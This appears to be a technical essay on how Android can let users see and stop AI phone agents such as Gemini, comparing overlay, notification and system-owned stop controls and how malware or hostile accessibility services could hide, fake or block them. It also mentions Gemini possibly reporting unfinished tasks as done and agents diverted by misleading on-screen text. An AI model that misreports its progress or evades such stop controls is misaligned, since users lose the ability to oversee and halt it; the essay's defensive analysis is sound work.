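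Android has to draw both the activity indicator and the stop control. If the agent draws them, a fault in the agent can remove them, and a dishonest developer can leave them out. Google warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it is not, so an agent's own report is poor evidence that it has finished.

Other windows must not be able to cover a phone agent's activity indicators or stop controls. TZRat hid real Settings pages behind a fake loading screen, and a similar window could hide a stop button. The stop control should accept a tap that has passed through another app's window, because discarding the tap would leave the agent running. An app could then trick someone into stopping a task, but that usually does less harm than preventing them from stopping one.

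A fake "Stop" button is also more dangerous than a fake Protected Confirmation screen. Answering the fake screen approves nothing, but a user who presses the fake button leaves the agent running and stops paying attention. Android can't prevent an app from drawing a lookalike in its own window, but it can keep the real indicator lit, in a place that apps cannot reach, until the task ends. A user who has pressed a fake button can then see that the agent is still working.

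The indicator should turn on whenever an agent controls an app, whatever interface the agent uses. Android's screen-sharing indicator depends on one recording interface, and TZRat avoided it by using another. Agents can send taps through Google's Computer Control framework, an accessibility service, Android Debug Bridge or a manufacturer's private interface, so malware could similarly avoid an indicator tied to only one of these. Accessibility services need some allowance because TalkBack and Switch Access operate apps all day, and users would learn nothing from an indicator that was always on. Android could leave the indicator off for accessibility tools, but a trojan could then avoid it by falsely declaring itself one.

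The stop control must also work without the agent's cooperation. If "Stop" only sends the agent a message, a tap the agent has already chosen may arrive after the user thinks the task is over. Android should first refuse all further input from the agent, then close the agent's display, and finally notify the agent. It should also wait for a new command from the user before letting the agent start again, since TZRat shows that software can restore access that the user has withdrawn.

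No stop control can undo what the agent has already done. For example, Google notes that items may stay in the shopping cart if a user doesn't complete an order Gemini prepared.

### Three designs compared

An agent's developer can draw a floating stop button as an overlay or post a notification with a stop button, or Android itself can provide and control both the indicator and the stop control. The table compares these designs. Its entries are based on how Android treats each kind of window and setting, not on attack tests. The last column describes a design that meets the requirements above, not a finished product.

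| Threat | Button the agent draws as an overlay | Notification the agent posts | Indicator and stop control owned by Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering window | Another app's overlay can hide it | Its icon is above ordinary overlays, but a full-screen app hides it along with the status bar | Stays above ordinary overlays, and above accessibility overlays if Android draws it on the top layer |
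| False copy | Any app with the overlay permission can draw an identical button | Another app can post a similar notification, though under its own name | An app can copy its appearance but not take its place on the screen |
| Hostile accessibility service | Can cover the button or intercept the user's tap | Can also close the notification shade or turn off the agent's notifications | Can interfere unless Android restricts how services cover, close and configure it |
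| Malware with developer-level access | Could withdraw the agent's overlay permission, which removes the button | Could turn off the agent's notifications | Could turn the indicator off unless Android protects its switch |

The overlay is the weakest design. It is vulnerable to hostile apps, and Android also hides overlays on its most sensitive screens, so an agent's floating stop button would disappear on the screens where a mistake could do serious damage.

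A notification avoids this because the notification shade appears above ordinary overlays, and Android shows which app posted it. But the agent controls when the notification appears and what its button does. A notification is a reasonable design for a trustworthy agent on a phone without malware.

In the system-owned design, the agent cannot control whether the indicator appears. Of the three designs, only this one could withstand a hostile accessibility service, and only if Android also limits what such a service can do to the indicator.

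### How Gemini's screen automation works

Google announced Gemini's screen automation in February 2026 for the Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26, at first in the United States and South Korea. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) reports that a November update brought it to Pixel 10 phones in India, Japan and the United Kingdom. *November Pixel Feature Drop Arrives for Pixel Phones!* (Tim, 2026) lists grocery orders and ride bookings among the tasks that owners can now run in the background.

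A ride booking would go roughly like this:

1. The user holds down the power button and asks Gemini for a ride to the airport.
2. If the ride company's service is already connected to Gemini, the agent uses that connection and does not operate the app's screen.
3. Otherwise, Android asks whether Gemini may automate the app. The user can allow this once or always.
4. Android opens the app on a virtual display, where Gemini takes screenshots and taps while the user does other things on the main screen.
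5. A notification shows that the task is under way. The user can tap "View progress" to watch, and "Take control" to operate the app in person.
6. Gemini hands the app back for the final booking. At any point before that, the user can tap "Stop task" in the notification, or "Stop response" and then "Stop task" in the chat.

A user who chooses "always" will not see the question again for that assistant. The indicator may then be the only sign of later activity, as with a lasting camera permission.

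Google makes several claims about these controls. Outsiders have checked some of them, either by using the feature or by reading Android's source code.

| What Google states | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|
| Gemini can use only the apps the user allows, and not the rest of the phone | utzcoz found code for this, along with a looser setting that blocks only the app that draws permission dialogs |
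| While Gemini works, the user sees a chip at the top of the screen and cannot dismiss it | This rests on Google's statement |
| The user can stop a task or take control at any time | Singh found both options on the page that shows Gemini's progress |
| Gemini asks for confirmation before a purchase | In Singh's trial, Gemini left the final payment to the user |
| The user can change Gemini's permission in its settings | Singh's Pixel 10 did not have this setting |
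| Android's Privacy Dashboard will list which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used | This was still a plan when Google described it |

The claims about the chip, purchases and the dashboard come from Google's *Android's Agentic Future*. It also promises that key parts of the security design are open source and that outside experts audit them. Anyone can check published code, but they cannot tell from it which settings Google has turned on in the phones it sells.

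Singh asked Gemini to compare Uber fares to the airport, fill a grocery cart and repeat an old coffee order. The trial shows that the controls are present when nothing interferes with them. A security test would also have to try to hide the chip behind an overlay, imitate it, and press or close it from another app's accessibility service.

### Which process ends the task

The button that a Gemini user presses probably belongs to the Google app, while the process that can end the task belongs to Android.

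According to utzcoz, the session runs in the system server, a central Android process separate from any app. The system server creates the virtual display and an artificial touchscreen, and every tap from the agent passes through it. It closes the session if the agent requests it, if the agent's process dies, or if Android itself triggers the closure. e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server* records that Google moved the core of this code out of the assistant's process, leaving the assistant only a "minimal" interface for a limited set of safe operations.

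This arrangement suits a stop control that works without the agent. Even if the AI model runs on a remote server, it can't tap anything on the phone once the system server has closed the session.

Gemini's "Stop task" button appears in a chat and in a notification. On Android, the app that posts a notification defines what its buttons do, so a press on "Stop task" most likely goes to the Google app, which then sends the system server a request to close the session. The page that shows Gemini's progress has a similar weakness, because Android supplies the live picture but utzcoz found that the assistant's app displays it.

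If this reading is right, the task would end if the Google app crashed, but not if a fault disabled the app's buttons while the automation kept running. Someone could test this by making the app ignore the stop request and checking whether Android still closes the session.

Android already has one stop button that works without the agent. utzcoz describes a system warning that appears when Android intercepts an app launch during an automated session. The warning offers "Wait" and "Stop", and "Stop" closes the virtual device directly. Google could give the chip the same function, so users would no longer depend on the assistant to stop a session.

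Until then, a user whose assistant ignores "Stop task" can try "Force stop" on the app's page in Settings. This kills the agent's process, so the system server should close the session. Few people would think of this in a hurry, and accessibility malware often closes such pages before the user can press anything.

The stop control also has to cover tasks that never appear on a screen. AppFunctions, a second framework, lets an app offer an agent specific functions, such as finding photos or reordering a meal. The agent calls the function and the app does the work in the background, so the user has no live view to open, and a stop control limited to virtual displays would leave the call running. When the caller cancels, Android signals the app and by default gives it five seconds before disconnecting.

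If several tasks can run at once, one press of the stop control should end them all, and the user can restart any that were harmless. According to Android Developers, Android permits one active Computer Control session at a time, while utzcoz found a limit of five in the code. The difference could come from a later change or from a setting, but a control that stops every task is safe under either limit.

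### When the indicator is hidden or nobody is looking

Google plans to replace a simple notification with Android Halo. Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo* (May 2026) describes it as a subtle sign at the top of the screen that shows what an agent is doing, and says it will arrive later in the year. In Android Authority's *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (2026), Sameer Samat, Google's president of Android, says that an agent will be able to use this space to give updates and ask for input. He also describes a container that the agent can't leave and that the user can minimise to the status bar.

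Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) likens Halo to the camera and microphone indicators. Halo's position on the screen is similar, but its trigger may be different. Android turns on the camera indicator when it records that an app is using the camera, whatever the app reports. Samat describes Halo as a place where agents report on themselves. If Halo lights up only when an agent sends an update, an agent could work without turning it on by sending none. Google could prevent this by having the system server turn Halo on at the start of every session and off at the end, and letting the agent supply only the details.

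Google is also making icons easier to hide. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 gives your status bar more breathing space*, report that the August beta let users hide individual system and notification icons, as Samsung and OnePlus phones already did. Android Authority found unreleased code for a switch that controls Halo's icon. Oberoi and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini is working on a ton of useful UI changes*, report another unreleased setting, which would hide the four-pointed star that can appear while Gemini runs in the background. They expect this setting to use Android's notification settings, which suggests that the star belongs to an ordinary notification from the Google app.

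This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's promise of a chip that the user can't dismiss, because the chip may be exempt. Users are also entitled to a tidy status bar. But malware with an accessibility service can change settings behind an overlay, so it can hide anything the user can hide. Google can allow a tidy status bar and still protect users by letting them hide the icon while agents are idle, but always showing it while an agent is operating an app.

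According to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), a Computer Control session cannot start on a locked phone, but an assistant can request that its virtual display stay unlocked after the user locks the phone. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) describes unreleased code that could let trusted apps automate tasks "even if the screen is locked", once the user had paired them with a PIN.

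Users can't see an indicator while their phone is in a pocket. For tasks that continue after locking, Android could vibrate briefly when the agent resumes work and show the stop control on the lock screen. Stopping should not require a PIN, which would let a stranger who picked up the phone end a grocery order but not start one.

An activity history helps people who missed the indicator. Samsung's *How to use AI assistant activity feature in Galaxy devices* shows that One UI 9, Samsung's version of Android, already has one. It lists each assistant's actions and their times for the past 24 hours or seven days. Google's planned history covers only 24 hours, so someone who checks on Monday would not see Saturday's actions. According to utzcoz, Android's code keeps records of AppFunctions calls for seven days, so a longer history looks feasible.

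Samsung cautions that its log covers "eligible" activities, which vary by phone and market, so an agent may have been active even if the log is empty. This would matter most with a malicious agent, which would have reason to use a route that the log does not record.

### Agents that did not come with the phone

Third-party agents do not get the same controls as Gemini. Android restricts Computer Control to assistants preinstalled by the phone's manufacturer and checks the digital certificate of any app that tries to use it. An agent that someone downloads can't open a session, so it doesn't get a virtual display that the system can close.

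Such an agent has to operate the user's own screen, usually through an accessibility service or Android Debug Bridge. Google's early prototype worked similarly, combining screen recording with the accessibility interface. The developer then has to build the indicator and the stop control, and can only use an overlay or a notification to show them.

Google has suggested that some of its newer features will cover more agents. It says Halo will work with "other supported agents" but doesn't define "supported". The August beta added an "Agents" page to the privacy settings, for agents that can "access info or take actions within apps". Android Authority thinks the page could include third-party agents, but it was empty during testing. Android Authority also infers from Google's wording that the planned Privacy Dashboard history may cover any assistant.

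These features would tell users more about third-party agents but would not give them a stop control that the system enforces. Google has a fair reason not to open Computer Control to everyone, since a trojan with its own virtual display could work entirely out of sight. But Android could offer an indicator and a stop control without the display. When an accessibility service that is not an accessibility tool starts tapping in other apps, Android could show the indicator, name the service, and let the user block its taps. That would cover legitimate agents and expose many trojans without requiring developers to opt in.

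### Stopping an agent with a screen reader or a switch

Any defence against hostile accessibility services can cause problems for people who use screen readers or switches. A blind user learns about the indicator from a screen reader, and a person who can't use a touchscreen presses "Stop" through Switch Access. If Android hid the indicator from accessibility services and rejected presses from them, malware could not tamper with the stop control, but these users could not stop an agent. They may also rely on agents more than most people.

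The conflict shrinks if Android treats each action separately. A disabled user needs a service that can read the indicator and press "Stop", but not one that can cover the indicator, turn it off in Settings or close the panel with the stop button.

| What a service might do | Does a disabled user need it? | What malware gains | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the indicator | Yes | Learns that an agent is working | Allow for every service |
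| Press "Stop" | Yes | Can interrupt a task | Allow for every service, and record which one pressed |
| Press "Allow" or "Always allow" for an agent | Yes | Can give an agent access to apps | Allow only for accessibility tools |
| Draw over the indicator | No, if a highlight can go around it | Can hide the agent's activity | Draw the indicator on the top layer |
| Close the stop panel | Yes, to leave it | Can keep the user from reaching "Stop" | Put "Stop" where it needs no panel |
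| Turn off the indicator | Only while no agent is working | Can hide the agent's activity | Ignore the setting during a task |

Android can let every accessibility service press "Stop" because a forged press takes access away from the agent. A forged press on "Allow" gives the agent access, so Android has to check where the press comes from. Google's check is weak because a trojan can falsely declare itself an accessibility tool. "Stop" doesn't need this check, so a blind user could press it with a sideloaded screen reader whose developer had never made the declaration.

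Malware could still annoy the user by stopping every task, perhaps at a bad moment, such as halfway through changing a hotel booking. But the user would notice that tasks kept ending, and a record of which service had pressed "Stop" would identify the malware. Malware designed to stay hidden therefore has little reason to do this.

"Take control" should follow the stricter rule because it puts the automated app, possibly with a half-completed payment, on the main screen, where a hostile accessibility service can operate it.

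The indicator must also work for people who cannot see it, so it needs a text label, such as "Gemini is using Uber", that a screen reader can speak or send to a braille display. Android could also vibrate once when a task starts and once when it ends. It should not make repeated spoken announcements, because they would interfere with whatever the screen reader was reading.

People who use switches need time to reach a stop button. Switch Access can highlight the items on a screen one after another until the user presses the switch. If there are 20 items and each stays highlighted for a second, reaching the last one takes 20 seconds. With the average gaps of 4 to 15 seconds that Qian and colleagues measured, an agent could make roughly one to five more taps in that time. Android should highlight "Stop" first or pause the agent as soon as the user opens its controls.

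A spoken "stop" would help someone who cannot see or touch the screen. Android itself would have to recognise the word, because if the agent's model interpreted the command, stopping would again depend on the agent.

A stop control for third-party agents must distinguish the agent from the user's other services. If pressing "Stop" shut off all accessibility services, a blind person would lose their screen reader when they ended the agent's task.

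### Malware that already has accessibility access

On-screen controls may seem pointless once malware has an accessibility service, because it can then cover much of the screen, intercept the user's taps and close any panel. It can also tap buttons itself, so it doesn't need the agent.

Most of this is correct for today's controls. A hostile service can navigate away from the notification shade, just as it now does from the page for uninstalling an app, so the user might be unable to press "Stop task" in time. Adding a warning or enlarging the button would make no difference.

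But the objection does not apply to most of the ways an agent goes wrong. Agents misread screens and tap the wrong items without any malware. Misleading text in a product description can divert them, and the app that redirected agents' taps in the study by Qian and colleagues had no sensitive permissions. In all these cases, nothing on the phone prevents the user from seeing a system indicator and pressing "Stop".

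Android can still limit malware that has accessibility access, because it decides which window is on top, which services may press a button and which settings apply during a task. Google can draw the indicator above the layer that accessibility overlays use. The system server can block an agent's taps no matter what a hostile service puts on the screen.

The user's tap on "Stop" is the hardest part to protect. A screen reader must receive touches before the apps underneath do, so that it can read an item aloud before the user activates it. A hostile accessibility service can use the same ability to block the tap. Android could send touches in one small area of the screen straight to the system, but a blind user might then stop a task by accident while exploring the screen by touch. Requiring a long press in that area would reduce the risk.

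The objection is much stronger when malware has developer-level access, because it might change the settings that control the indicator. Protecting those settings from developer tools would help, but the user still needs a way to act without using the screen.

### A physical stop button

A physical button still works when a black window covers the display or a hostile service intercepts every touch. An app also can't fake a physical button the way it can fake one on the screen.

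The power button is the obvious choice for a stop control, partly because it already starts the agent. In Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), the user begins a task with a long press. But someone who holds the button in alarm to stop Gemini might open a new conversation instead. While an agent is working, Android could make the long press end the task first.

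The press would have to stop the agent directly, because if it only opened a menu, malware could block that menu, as some already does with the power menu. Android would also have to handle the press before any app or accessibility service received it, and vibrate to confirm that the system server had closed the session, so that the user would know the agent had stopped even if the screen showed something else.

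Accidental presses would end some tasks, because phones get squeezed in pockets and bags. This would be a minor inconvenience for a grocery order but could be a serious problem for a long job, so Android might keep the virtual display for a few minutes with the agent's input blocked, and let the user resume.

A person with limited hand movement may be unable to press a button on the side of a phone and may use a large external switch instead, whose signal normally goes to Switch Access. Android could let the owner register one such switch as a stop button and handle its signal itself, so that this person has the same protection from a hostile service as everyone else. Users would still need the indicator to know when to press a physical stop button.

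The button would rely on software to respond to it, so an attacker who controls the kernel could ignore the press and fake the vibration. As a last resort, users of many phones can force a restart by holding down the power button, alone or with a volume button. The restart ends every session on the phone and stops RatHat's background program. But TZRat keeps its debugging connection available after a restart, so its operators might reconnect.

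Restarting the phone may not end a task the agent is running off the phone. Gemini handles Gmail, Google Sheets and some other services through direct connections, without operating their apps on the phone. If it is sending emails that way, the user may have to stop it from another device.
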